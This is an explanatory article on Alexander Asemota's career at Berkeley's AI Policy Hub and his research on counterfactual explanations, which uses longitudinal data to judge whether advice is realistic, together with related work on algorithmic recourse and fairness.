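# Alexander Asemota: career and research on explainable and fair machine learning

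## Who is Alexander Asemota, and what does he study?

Alexander Asemota is a researcher in statistics and machine learning. His published work is about how to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, and how to tell whether those decisions treat groups fairly. In 2022, he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and became one of the first six fellows of the university's AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students to develop policy on artificial intelligence. He has since co-written a 2024 paper on whether past changes in people's lives can show which advice is realistic, and another, revised in 2026, on whether unfairness comes from a model or its data.

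### Career

Searches of Berkeley's department pages, thesis records and professional profiles found nothing about where or what Alexander Asemota studied before he came to the university. The earliest dated record of him there is from 2022, when the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), a University of California research centre that helped found the AI Policy Hub, announced the Hub's first fellows. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* lists him as one of five doctoral students but doesn't give his department. He may be in the Department of Statistics, given the kind of papers he writes, but no source confirms it.

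He next appears on 20 April 2023, among the speakers in CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*. In March 2024 he appears as first author of *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, written with Giles Hooker of the University of Pennsylvania. The paper gives his affiliation as Berkeley, again without a department. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2025) does the same, including in its 2026 revision.

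The 2026 Berkeley affiliation does not prove that Asemota was still a student there or that Berkeley employed him, because authors often list the university where they did the work even after leaving it. Whether and when he finished his doctorate is unknown, as is any later post.

His doctoral advisor is also unknown. Hooker is the obvious candidate because he co-wrote both papers, but no source calls him Asemota's advisor. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Giles Hooker* lists four doctoral students, who all graduated from Cornell between 2014 and 2017, and Asemota is not among them. His absence is weak evidence, since the database depends on people sending in names and many never do.

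### The AI Policy Hub

CITRIS and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, two University of California research centres, launched the Hub in March 2022. CITRIS took part through its Policy Lab, which studies technology and society, and the Center through its AI Security Initiative. Brandie Nonnecke, director of the Policy Lab, and Jessica Newman, a scholar affiliated with CITRIS, directed the Hub together. CITRIS described it at the launch as a programme to train researchers in developing "governance and policy frameworks" for AI, with the first group of graduate students due to start that autumn. Nonnecke hoped it would strengthen research across disciplines and bring a wider range of people into AI policy.

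The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, began funding the AI Policy Hub in 2022, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*. The institute's grant page, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), lists a recommended amount of $600,000 without specifying the years it covers, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, paid for Asemota's cohort.

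Each fellow researched a specialised AI topic and developed policy recommendations. According to the Future of Life Institute, fellows in return received mentoring from faculty and staff, hands-on training, introductions to policymakers and a chance to present their work at a public symposium. A fellowship lasted about an academic year. The first cohort started in autumn 2022, and the second was in place for 2023–24, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*.

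Asemota's fellow doctoral students in that first cohort were Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Zoe Kahn and Cedric Whitney. The sixth member was a master's student, whom CITRIS called Zhouyan Lin when announcing the cohort and Zhouyan Liu when reporting on the symposium.

All six presented at the symposium in April. CITRIS gave the day without the year, but the only April between the first cohort's start and the second's arrival was in 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, and Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor, gave the keynotes. Newman told CITRIS that the Hub had to study what AI was already doing, from technical, political, legal and ethical angles, and look far enough ahead that policies would not be "out of date by the time they are enacted". CITRIS did not report what Asemota spoke about.

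The CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub* describes a range of talks by a later cohort at the 2025 symposium. One engineering student spoke on letting users set their own level of privacy without making a model less reliable, a law student on safeguards for AI in legal proceedings, and a social welfare student on how to involve the people an AI system affects. Over three cohorts, the Hub took in 18 fellows, with 11 Berkeley faculty members as advisors. CITRIS doesn't say which faculty members advised which fellows, and advising a fellowship is different from supervising a doctorate.

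The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also has a page for a policy white paper by Asemota. This section does not cover the paper's recommendations.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and the bank's software rejects her application. The software uses a machine-learning model, a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. The bank has records of earlier borrowers' incomes, debts and ages, and of whether they repaid. A training procedure adjusts the rule until its predictions match those records as closely as possible, and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants. Mathematically, the model is a function $f$ that takes a list $x$ of facts about a person, called features, and returns 1 for approval or 0 for refusal.

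A bank's lending model can combine hundreds of features in ways that don't match any loan officer's reasoning. Nobody at the bank wrote down the rule it follows, and nobody there may be able to explain it. *Advances In Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Fair Machine Learning, And The Intersections Thereof*, a 2024 dissertation from the University of California, Davis, traces two fields of research to this difficulty. Explainable machine learning develops methods for describing how a model works in terms people can follow, and fair machine learning tries to correct or avoid unfair outcomes.

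Some researchers build "glass-box" models, which are simple enough in structure for a person to read directly. Hooker co-authored a 2013 paper on such models. Other researchers leave the model as it is and explain individual predictions afterward. Such an explanation might tell the woman that her credit-card debt counted heavily against her. That is useful, but she would still have to guess how much of the debt she needed to pay off.

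A counterfactual explanation states how a person's data would have to differ for the model to give a different decision. An example is "Had your card debt been $4,500 instead of $8,000, the bank would have approved the loan." Asemota and Hooker credit the term to a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They also point out that counterfactual explanations are meant for the data subject, the person whose data went into the model, while most explanation techniques are meant for other audiences.

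A toy model with invented weights shows how a method finds one. The bank gives one point for every $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts two points for every $1,000 of card debt and one point for every year of age above 30, and approves anyone who reaches 20 points. The applicant earns $40,000, owes $8,000 and is 41. Her score is 40 − 16 − 11 = 13, seven points short. Any of the following changes would bring her to exactly 20.

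| Change to the applicant's data | Points gained | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by $7,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Card debt falls by $3,500 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Income rises by $3,000 and card debt falls by $2,000 | 3 + 4 | 5 |
| Age falls by 7 years | 7 | 7 |

The last column shows the total change, counting each $1,000 and each year as one unit. Wachter and her colleagues measured distance this way, summing the absolute differences between the person's real data and the altered version, and looked for the smallest total. Their method would therefore produce the advice to pay off $3,500 of debt.

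Asemota and Hooker state the general problem in a form that covers many methods at once:

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathrm{pen}_x(e)$$

Here $x$ is the original applicant and $e$ is an altered version of her. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the altered versions the method accepts, usually those that get the desired prediction, and $\mathrm{pen}_x(e)$ is a penalty that usually grows as $e$ moves away from $x$. The explanation $e^*$ is the acceptable version with the lowest penalty. Methods differ in what they accept, what they penalise and how they search. The search can be done by hand for the toy model, but a model with hundreds of interacting features needs an algorithm.

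The choice of penalty can change the recommendation. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds of dollars, the same $3,500 would count as 35 units, and the method would recommend a pay rise or a lower age instead. Asemota and Hooker use a common remedy, which is to divide each numerical change by how widely that feature varies in the data.

All four rows of the table are valid, meaning that the model gives the altered data the desired prediction. But the fourth is useless as advice because nobody can become seven years younger. Asemota and Hooker call a counterfactual plausible if it respects the constraints of reality, so lowering a person's age or changing their ethnicity is implausible. The toy model's arithmetic doesn't rule out the fourth row, so somebody has to add that constraint, either as a limit on what the method accepts or as an extra penalty.

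Even a plausible change may be impossible for the person who receives the advice. Asemota and Hooker call a counterfactual achievable if that particular person could make the change. They give the example of education, which people in general can get more of, though a given individual may not be able to. Similarly, in the loan example, paying off $3,500 is an ordinary thing to do, but it may be impossible for someone whose rent has just gone up.

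These distinctions matter for recourse, a person's ability to change an unfavourable automated decision by acting on what they are told. Explaining a decision and offering recourse are separate tasks. Karimi, who works on the same problem, describes the first on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Amir Hossein Karimi* as explaining how a system reached its decision on a matter such as bail, a loan or medication, and the second as suggesting actions that would lead to a better decision. The row about age could explain the decision rather well, since it would show the applicant that the bank holds her age against her, but it gives her nothing to act on.

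For recourse, a counterfactual has to be achievable as well as valid. The bank has the applicant's income and debts on file, but no record of what she could change. Asemota and Hooker argue that anyone producing such explanations in large numbers has to rely on a proxy for what people can change, and that the usual proxies allow too much unrealistic advice. They propose using longitudinal data, which are repeated measurements of the same people at different times.

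## Can past changes in people's lives show which advice is realistic?

Experiments in Asemota and Hooker's 2024 paper suggest that past changes can filter out a lot of unrealistic advice, but past changes can't show that a particular person could follow the rest. The paper starts from the general search for the counterfactual with the lowest penalty, which ignores what people can do unless someone adds that to the search.

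Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) encountered this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. One Black student had a below-average prediction and an exam score of 28. The search found that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that the model depends on race, but it is useless as advice because the student cannot change race.

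### Three substitutes for knowing what people can do

The simplest common proxy for what people can change is a set of rules written by the user. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) lets an analyst specify that gender must stay the same, that age can only rise, and that anyone who gets a higher degree must also age by more than four years. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) offer simpler controls in DiCE, the program that Asemota and Hooker later tested. A user can freeze a feature or limit its range. When Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE on US census data without a rule linking education to age, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed someone's education were infeasible. Most of those gave the person a higher degree without making them older.

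A rule about age fixes that mistake. Rules are harder to write for changes that are possible but very unlikely, such as a 58-year-old cleaner becoming a surgeon, and a dataset with hundreds of features would need many such rules.

Other methods favour counterfactuals that resemble people in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) argues that a combination of features unlike anything in the training data would be hard to trust and hard to achieve. *FACE* (2019) also requires a chain of common profiles connecting the applicant to the counterfactual. But many datasets record each person only once, so the profiles in the chain belong to different people. A dataset may include many 30-year-old nurses and many 38-year-old doctors without including anyone who went from one job to the other.

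A causal graph, the third substitute, is a diagram of which features affect which others. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example of what it adds. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. A rise of 0.5 in income would be enough if spending stayed the same, but people who earn more may also spend more. If spending goes up by half of any rise in income, the applicant needs a rise of 1. If it goes up by the whole rise, no rise will be enough.

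It is hard to know which causal graph is correct. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* that several graphs can fit the same data and imply different effects for the same action. Savings might reduce a mortgage applicant's debt, or debt might prevent the applicant from saving, and in their example the least demanding advice under either graph fails under the other. One response is to give only advice that works under every candidate graph, but then many people get none. In a test on 1,000 simulated cases, relaxing this requirement raised the number of people who received advice from 341 to 436, but the number whose advice worked fell from 251 to 184.

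### The longitudinal distance

Asemota and Hooker look instead at how the same people's data have changed over time. Suppose a bank holds records of its customers from two dates. Subtracting each customer's earlier record from the later one gives an observed change, $D_i$. A counterfactual also amounts to a change, $e - x$, from the applicant's real data $x$ to the altered version $e$, so the bank can compare the two. Asemota and Hooker pick out the $s$ observed changes most similar to the proposed one and average the gaps:

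$$L(x,e) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} d(e - x,\, D_i)$$

Here $d$ measures the gap between two changes, and $D_1, \dots, D_s$ are the $s$ observed changes closest to the proposed one. A low result means that several people's lives have changed much as the advice proposes. With $s = 1$, a single odd case could make a proposal look realistic.

In an invented example, four earlier customers' income and card debt changed by (2, 0), (8, 0), (12, 1) and (0, 2), in thousands of dollars. The first customer, for instance, earned $2,000 more and owed the same. Here $d$ adds up the absolute differences, and $s = 2$, so the longitudinal distance is the average of the two smallest gaps. A proposal to earn $10,000 more with no change in debt, (10, 0), has gaps of 8, 2, 3 and 12 from the four observed changes, and a longitudinal distance of 2.5. A proposal that also cuts debt by $5,000, (10, −5), has gaps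 of 13, 7, 8 and 17 and a distance of 7.5. The repayment makes the proposal look less realistic because none of the four customers reduced their debt.

| Proposed change (income, debt) | Ordinary size of the change | Two smallest gaps | Longitudinal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| (10, −5) | 15 | 7 and 8 | 7.5 |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 1 and 5 | 3 |
| (0, −3.5) | 3.5 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 5.5 |

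The last two rows are options from the earlier loan example, where paying off $3,500 of debt ranked above a $7,000 raise because it was the smaller change. The longitudinal distance reverses that order. It also rates the $10,000 raise as slightly more realistic than the $7,000 one, because $10,000 falls between two raises that customers really got. That is a good reason to keep an ordinary penalty on the size of the change as well, as Asemota and Hooker do.

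These sums leave the features unscaled. In their census experiment, Asemota and Hooker scaled numerical features by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median, and categorical features such as occupation by how often they changed in the records. In their hospital experiment, they divided by the average absolute deviation plus a tiny constant. If a feature never changes in the records, its deviation is zero, so they divide by the constant alone, and a change of one unit adds about 100,000 to the distance. This means nobody has to write a rule that religion is fixed. Unfortunately, it also penalises features that people could have changed but didn't during the period the records cover.

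### The search

The distance can grade advice from an existing method, or it can steer a new search. For the second purpose Asemota and Hooker use a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates over many rounds and borrows from Schleich and Zhang. Their version works like this:

1. The algorithm makes many copies of the applicant's data and alters one feature, or one group of linked features, in each.
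2. It runs every copy through the model and scores it. An approved copy's score is its distance from the applicant. A refused copy takes an extra penalty, large enough to rank it below every approved one.
3. It keeps the 100 best copies and discards the rest.
4. Crossover combines pairs of survivors. If one has a higher income and the other a lower debt, the new copy has both.
5. Mutation alters a further feature in each survivor.
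6. The algorithm scores the old and new copies together and goes back to step 3. It stops when the model approves all of the top five and the same five lead for two rounds running.

Asemota and Hooker run one genetic algorithm with two different objectives, both of which penalise the size of the change. The "Default" objective also penalises the number of features changed, while the "Longitudinal" objective penalises the longitudinal distance instead. Their search is less strict about approval than Schleich and Zhang's, since it can return copies that the model still rejects.

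A genetic algorithm needs only the model's predictions. Some of DiCE's methods instead follow the slope of the model's output, which works only for differentiable models such as neural networks, according to InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*. Asemota and Hooker's census model used gradient boosting, which typically adds up many small decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

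### Hospital patients

The first experiment used the distance only to evaluate the counterfactuals. Asemota and Hooker used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of the 229 test patients from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records.

DiCE looks for several different options at once, in the hope that at least one will suit the person. In the version that Mothilal and colleagues published, it searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that together minimise

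$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{loss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired prediction, and the second penalises distance from the original person. The third uses the determinant of $K$ to reward variety. $K$ is a matrix of similarities, in which two counterfactuals at distance $d$ have similarity $1/(1+d)$. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much closeness and variety count. None of the terms depends on whether anyone has ever made such a change.

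Asemota and Hooker first let DiCE change any feature. It changed 30 on average, and about half of the counterfactuals altered something the patient could not change, such as religion or hospital ward. The longitudinal distance was above 100,000 for 74% of the counterfactuals. They counted a counterfactual as plausible if its distance was below that of a change that had occurred once in the training records. Even by this generous test, fewer than a third of the patients received at least one plausible counterfactual out of ten.

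They then allowed changes only to vital signs. DiCE now changed five features on average, no distance exceeded 20, and every counterfactual was plausible. But DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients. Asemota and Hooker see a tension between plausibility and validity, because a constraint that keeps advice realistic may also rule out changing the features the prediction depends on.

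The restriction looks better if one counts the patients who got plausible advice. There were 120 with the restriction and at most 76 (fewer than a third of 229) without it.

The longitudinal distance added little for vital signs because they change at similar rates, so it roughly followed the ordinary distance. It made more difference when DiCE could change every feature, because altering one that rarely changes could increase the distance sharply. But even a plausible change in vital signs may not be achievable, since patients can't simply decide to lower their heart rates, even though heart rates do fall.

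### Simulated careers

In the second experiment, Asemota and Hooker used the longitudinal distance to generate advice. They trained a model on Adult-Income, a common research dataset of Americans' demographic and economic details, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, as 24% of people in the data did. They also trained it with a threshold of $30,000, which 44% exceeded, to see whether realistic advice was easier to find for a more common outcome.

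Adult-Income has no longitudinal data, so Asemota and Hooker simulated some. In their simulation, randomly chosen people swapped occupation, working hours and capital gains or losses with others at the same level of education. Some people first moved up a level of education. Everyone aged one to ten years, but race, nationality and marital status never changed.

Both objectives then produced ten counterfactuals for each person in the test set whose predicted income was below the threshold, with no rules about which features could change.

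| Measure | Default, $30,000 | Longitudinal, $30,000 | Default, $50,000 | Longitudinal, $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean validity | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| People with ten valid counterfactuals | 75% | 65% | 72% | 31% |
| Counterfactuals that change an immutable feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

Mean validity is the share of a person's ten counterfactuals that get the desired prediction, averaged over everyone. At the $50,000 threshold, it falls from 0.93 under the Default objective to 0.53 under the Longitudinal objective, but the Longitudinal objective produces more counterfactuals that are both valid and free of immutable changes. At that threshold, 84% of the Default counterfactuals change something immutable, so at most 16% can meet both conditions, compared with 53% of the Longitudinal ones. At $30,000, the figures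 are at most 27% for Default and 90% for Longitudinal.

The zeros in the bottom row are unsurprising because the simulation never changed anyone's race or nationality, so the penalty for changing them was enormous from the start. The experiment shows that the algorithm stays close to the histories it receives, which is useful, but it would have followed bad histories just as closely. The Default figures may also be a little harsh, because Asemota and Hooker count marital status as immutable here, though they acknowledge it can change in practice.

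Two people from the test set illustrate why fewer Longitudinal counterfactuals are valid. Subject A is a 33-year-old Black woman with some college education who has never married and works 40 hours a week in an executive job for the federal government. The top two Default counterfactuals both raise her predicted income above $50,000. One makes her 38, white and married, and lists her as a husband. The other makes her 39, married and a native of Scotland. The top two Longitudinal counterfactuals keep her race, marital status, relationship and native country the same and move her into a transport job, one at 35 with the same hours and the other at 37 with 50 hours a week. The model still predicts less than $50,000 for both, and none of her Longitudinal counterfactuals is valid.

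Asemota and Hooker attribute this largely to the data. Women and Black people earn less on average in Adult-Income, and the model uses those disparities in its predictions. Subject A therefore starts further from a favorable prediction than a white man would, and the easiest ways to reach one involve features she can't change.

Subject B is a 37-year-old married white man with a high-school education who works 55 hours a week in protective services for a state government. His top two Longitudinal counterfactuals are both valid. In the first, he is 53, has a vocational associate degree and works 48 hours a week. In the second, he is 46 and has a bachelor's degree and a job in the armed forces. The first adds 16 years to his age, although nobody in the simulation aged by more than ten years, so the distance evidently penalizes unfamiliar changes but doesn't rule them out.

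One of Subject B's Default counterfactuals has him working an hour less a week and selling things for himself. It is also valid, changes nothing immutable and is arguably the most practical of all his counterfactuals, so the simpler objective doesn't always give worse advice. The dataset has no information on achievability, such as whether he could afford to study or find enough customers.

### What the histories leave open

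People don't choose many of the changes in their records. A borrower's debt may fall because a relative paid it, and a patient's blood pressure may fall because of treatment or because the illness passed. A low longitudinal distance shows that such changes happen, but this is weaker evidence that advice is realistic than knowing that people can make the changes themselves.

Plečko and colleagues study what they call recourse data, which would come closer to showing which advice is realistic. These data pair observations of the same person before and after an intervention. In their example, a student fails an exam, starts attending office hours and retakes the exam. The student's ability probably stays the same between attempts, but sleep and stress may change, so a better mark can't be attributed entirely to the office hours.

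The longitudinal distance also does not account for where people started. Large raises among recent graduates would make the same raise look realistic for someone close to retirement. Asemota and Hooker suggest that later work should consider a person's current features and the steps between one state and another.

Neither experiment tests advice that an algorithm has generated from real people's histories, which is what a bank would need. The hospital experiment uses real histories, but only to grade counterfactuals generated by DiCE. The census experiment generates new counterfactuals from invented histories.

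Finally, the method is slow because it compares every candidate with every observed change. Schleich and Zhang report that their search examines tens of thousands of candidates. With 10,000 candidates and 50,000 customer histories, a bank would need 500 million comparisons to advise one applicant. Asemota and Hooker suggest grouping similar changes and comparing each candidate with a typical member of each group.

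## Do counterfactual explanations give people a way to change a decision?

Counterfactual explanations can give people a way to change a decision, but only if the advice suits their circumstances and still works by the time they have followed it. Asemota and Hooker are more sceptical about this than you might expect from their method, and argue at the end of their 2024 paper that better algorithms alone can't provide recourse.

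### Justification and recourse

Asemota and Hooker ask, "Are we using explainability for justification or for recourse?" To justify a refusal, a bank only has to show why its model reached it, but to offer recourse, the bank has to find out what would be useful to the applicant.

Their answer seems to mix up "the former" and "the latter". They write that "the latter" is often attainable with existing methods, while "the former" needs more than technical solutions. Taken literally, this means that recourse is often attainable and justification is harder. But they say the easier aim only requires showing why a decision is justified, and the rest of the discussion is about how hard recourse is. They almost certainly meant that existing methods can often justify a decision but can't provide recourse by themselves.

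Counterfactual explanations may give plausible advice that a person can't follow. In the census experiment, the advice was often to change occupation, but a particular person may lack the qualifications, live in the wrong place or have personal commitments that rule it out.

The other reason is that the model may rely on a trait people can't change, either directly or through features that stand in for it. A whole group may then have no plausible way to get the desired decision. In the toy lending model, the applicant had 13 points and needed 20. Suppose the bank also subtracts 20 points from anyone born abroad. An applicant born abroad with the same income, debt and age would have −7 points. Paying off all $8,000 of her card debt would add 16, and she would still need an $11,000 raise. Even a better search couldn't find her an easy path, so the bank would have to change the model.

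Asemota and Hooker's evidence for this second reason is weaker than their argument for it. Some people in the census experiment got no valid counterfactual from the Longitudinal objective, but the algorithm returned only ten counterfactuals per person and may have missed a realistic path. They illustrate the disparity with two individuals and don't report results by race or sex.

Asemota and Hooker wrote a shorter version, *Using Longitudinal Data for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, for an August 2024 workshop in Barcelona. Its abstract still mentions this discussion, but the main text leaves it out.

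### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change a future one. A counterfactual that is useless as advice can still help someone understand or contest a decision. The law student in their example could not act on a counterfactual that changed the student's race to white, but could use it to object that the model depended on race.

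Contesting a decision may also be easier than changing the circumstances it was based on. A bank may hold more facts about an applicant than she can check, perhaps thousands. If a counterfactual mentions her income, she knows to check that record first, and she might find that the bank lists $40,000 when she earns $50,000. Correcting that mistake doesn't alter her other data, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals can be useful without a causal model.

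They also saw a practical advantage in explaining decisions without disclosing the model. Neural networks could already have more than ten million parameters, and a person can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so a full description would be little use to most applicants. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming the system. They read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as containing no legally binding right to an explanation, and proposed that organisations go further than the law by giving counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

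They were more cautious about using counterfactuals to change future decisions, warning that changing one feature might change others and that the advice suited models that changed little over time. Asemota and Hooker's objections therefore weaken the case for using counterfactuals as advice, but leave most of the case for using them to understand or contest decisions.

### From a profile to an action

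Someone who wants a different decision needs to know what to do, and a nearby data point doesn't tell them. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate the question of what profile would have got the loan from the question of what actions would have produced that profile. They recommend searching for the action directly. In the notation of the loan example, the problem is

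$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_a) = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of actions available to the applicant, and $x_a$ is her data after she takes action $a$ and its side effects occur. The best action $a^*$ is the one that gets her the loan with the least effort.

Side effects can make advice fail, as in the earlier example of income and spending, but they can also make a decision easier to change. If a $5,000 raise leads the toy applicant's card debt to fall by $1,000, she gains seven points and gets the loan. Without the drop in debt, she would need a $7,000 raise.

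The survey covers more than 50 technical papers. The vast majority of their methods search for profiles rather than actions, partly because finding actions requires a causal graph. Asemota and Hooker think working out such a graph for dozens or hundreds of features is largely intractable.

Longitudinal data is a partial substitute. The longitudinal distance can penalise changes that don't occur together, such as changing profession while gaining years in the current job, but it can't show what caused what. Asemota and Hooker also note that people may change differently once they start receiving recommendations.

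### Understanding before recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object to treating recourse as the ethical gold standard and would put understanding first. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. The explanation about debt and income gives the applicant something to do, but it hides the main reason for the refusal.

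They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next flat, but the advice would shift responsibility away from the landlord.

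Advice is also based on assumptions about how people should live. For instance, a recommendation to cut non-essential spending may imply that church donations or family gatherings are unnecessary.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a further risk, which they call "explanation hacking". One decision can have thousands of counterfactuals, so a company can keep searching until it finds one that suits it, much as a researcher can keep reanalysing data until a result looks statistically significant. They want developers to commit to a method and its assumptions in advance, and they want organisations to always include an explanation aimed at understanding. They would still allow advice alongside that explanation, but would call the advice a recommendation.

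Longitudinal data can make the concealment worse. In the census experiment, the Default counterfactuals for Subject A changed her race or marital status, which was bad advice but strongly suggested that the model relied on those features. The Longitudinal counterfactuals left those features unchanged, so they didn't reveal this. A bank that used the longitudinal distance to choose advice would also need to explain the decision separately to avoid hiding discrimination.

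Sullivan and Kasirzadeh put understanding first, but they don't offer a method for identifying a decision's main reasons, and they concede that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for finding them. Their position is otherwise close to Asemota and Hooker's, since both pairs separate explaining a decision from helping someone change it.

### A test with career advice

Few of these arguments draw on evidence about what people do with the explanations. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) studied this in three online experiments, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. They analysed results from 100, 100 and 102 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks.

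Participants played career counsellors to fictional students who had failed to get internships. Each student's CV listed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. Participants read an explanation of the rejection and chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, with each course adding one star. The students were struggling to pay their rent, so participants had to get them accepted as quickly as possible and earned a larger bonus for doing it faster.

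The first experiment compared a counterfactual, which gave star ratings that would have succeeded, with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. Lenders already use similar lists in credit scoring. The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown together. Every participant used both kinds of explanation in their experiment.

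The researchers also varied the timetable. In the aligned version, a student could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters. In the misaligned version, those courses took three semesters, although another successful combination took two. The algorithm that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable or the rent.

| Result, with reason codes second | One counterfactual | Bar chart | Two counterfactuals |
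|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 88.1% vs 72.3% |
| Semesters needed, aligned | 2.00 vs 2.08 | 2.09 vs 2.06 | 2.00 vs 2.01 |
| Semesters needed, misaligned | 2.90 vs 2.47 | 2.62 vs 2.52 | 2.95 vs 2.36 |
| Participants who preferred it | 74% vs 26% | 76% vs 24% | 75% vs 25% |

The semester figures cover only accepted applications. The differences in acceptance were not statistically significant for one counterfactual or the bar chart, and the aligned differences were not significant for the bar chart or two counterfactuals.

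A single counterfactual did not get more students accepted, and it slowed them down when the timetable did not favor its recommendations. Most participants followed those recommendations. With reason codes, they more often thought about time and looked for another route. Yet about three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactual, often because it was more specific.

Showing participants two counterfactuals raised acceptance. It also saved time in an extra condition where one of the two fitted the timetable: participants took an average of 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for those given reason codes. When neither fitted, participants still tended to follow one of them. This matches Asemota and Hooker's view that offering varied counterfactuals helps but can't guarantee a realistic option.

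The participants were advising invented students, and the researchers designed the misaligned timetable to make the counterfactual slow to follow. The study shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real applicants. It is still good evidence that plausible advice may not be achievable. Records of past students might show that many took these courses, but not that this student was about to lose her home.

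### When advice goes out of date

*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) describes how an applicant can follow a bank's advice and still be refused because the bank has retrained its model in the meantime. Suppose the bank tells the toy applicant in January that paying off $3,500 would get her a loan. By December she has paid it off and has the 20 points she needed. But the bank has since fitted its model to newer borrowers and now requires 22, so it refuses her again.

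The advice can fail even if the bank doesn't change the model. The toy applicant loses a point every birthday, so if she takes two years to pay off the debt, she will have 18 points instead of 20. De Toni, Teso and colleagues studied this problem in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), using a fixed model and changing data. In their simulations, advice from existing methods failed more often when the trends in the data were stronger. Their own method forecasts how the data will change and looks for actions that should work at a chosen future date. Its advice failed less often, but it needs a good forecast.

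Longitudinal data can help here because a forecast needs a record of past changes. Asemota and Hooker's method already allows for some ageing. Subject A's top Longitudinal counterfactuals made her a few years older, so the model assessed her at an age she might reach by the time she had followed the advice. But past records don't show how the bank will retrain its model, and they may be a poor guide to a sudden recession.

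Wachter and colleagues suggested that the bank could contractually promise approval to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Ferrario and Loi point out that keeping every such promise in a severe downturn would mean lending to people the bank now expects to default, which could ruin the bank. They suggest giving promises an expiry date or stating in advance the circumstances in which they will lapse. The bank could also add its past advice to the data when it retrains the model, which would make the new model more likely to approve people who followed that advice. It could also tell applicants how often it expects to honour its advice, so that they know the risk before spending a year following it.

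### Later work

Two searches, neither exhaustive, found no work from 2025 or 2026 that cites or extends Asemota and Hooker's paper. Other work from those years addresses related problems. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) presents a method for records of activities that must follow rules over time. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals for data such as sensor readings or heart traces, notes that the field has no universal measure of whether a change over time is plausible.

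Some recent methods still use the substitutes that Asemota and Hooker criticised. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) aims to be fair to both individuals and groups, but it relies on users to choose which features may change and treats a counterfactual as plausible if it resembles the existing data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes model training so that the model's counterfactuals are easier to act on. On one test dataset, this made them about 26% to 51% more plausible by the paper's own measure.

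## Does unfairness come from the model or from the data?

Unfairness can come from the model or the data. A model may score one group lower because of an accident in its training, or because the groups already differ in the data, in which case any accurate model will do the same. In the 2024 census experiment, Asemota and Hooker attributed much of Subject A's difficulty to the data but didn't measure how much. In *Targeted Learning for Data Fairness* (2025), they proposed a way to measure unfairness in the data itself.

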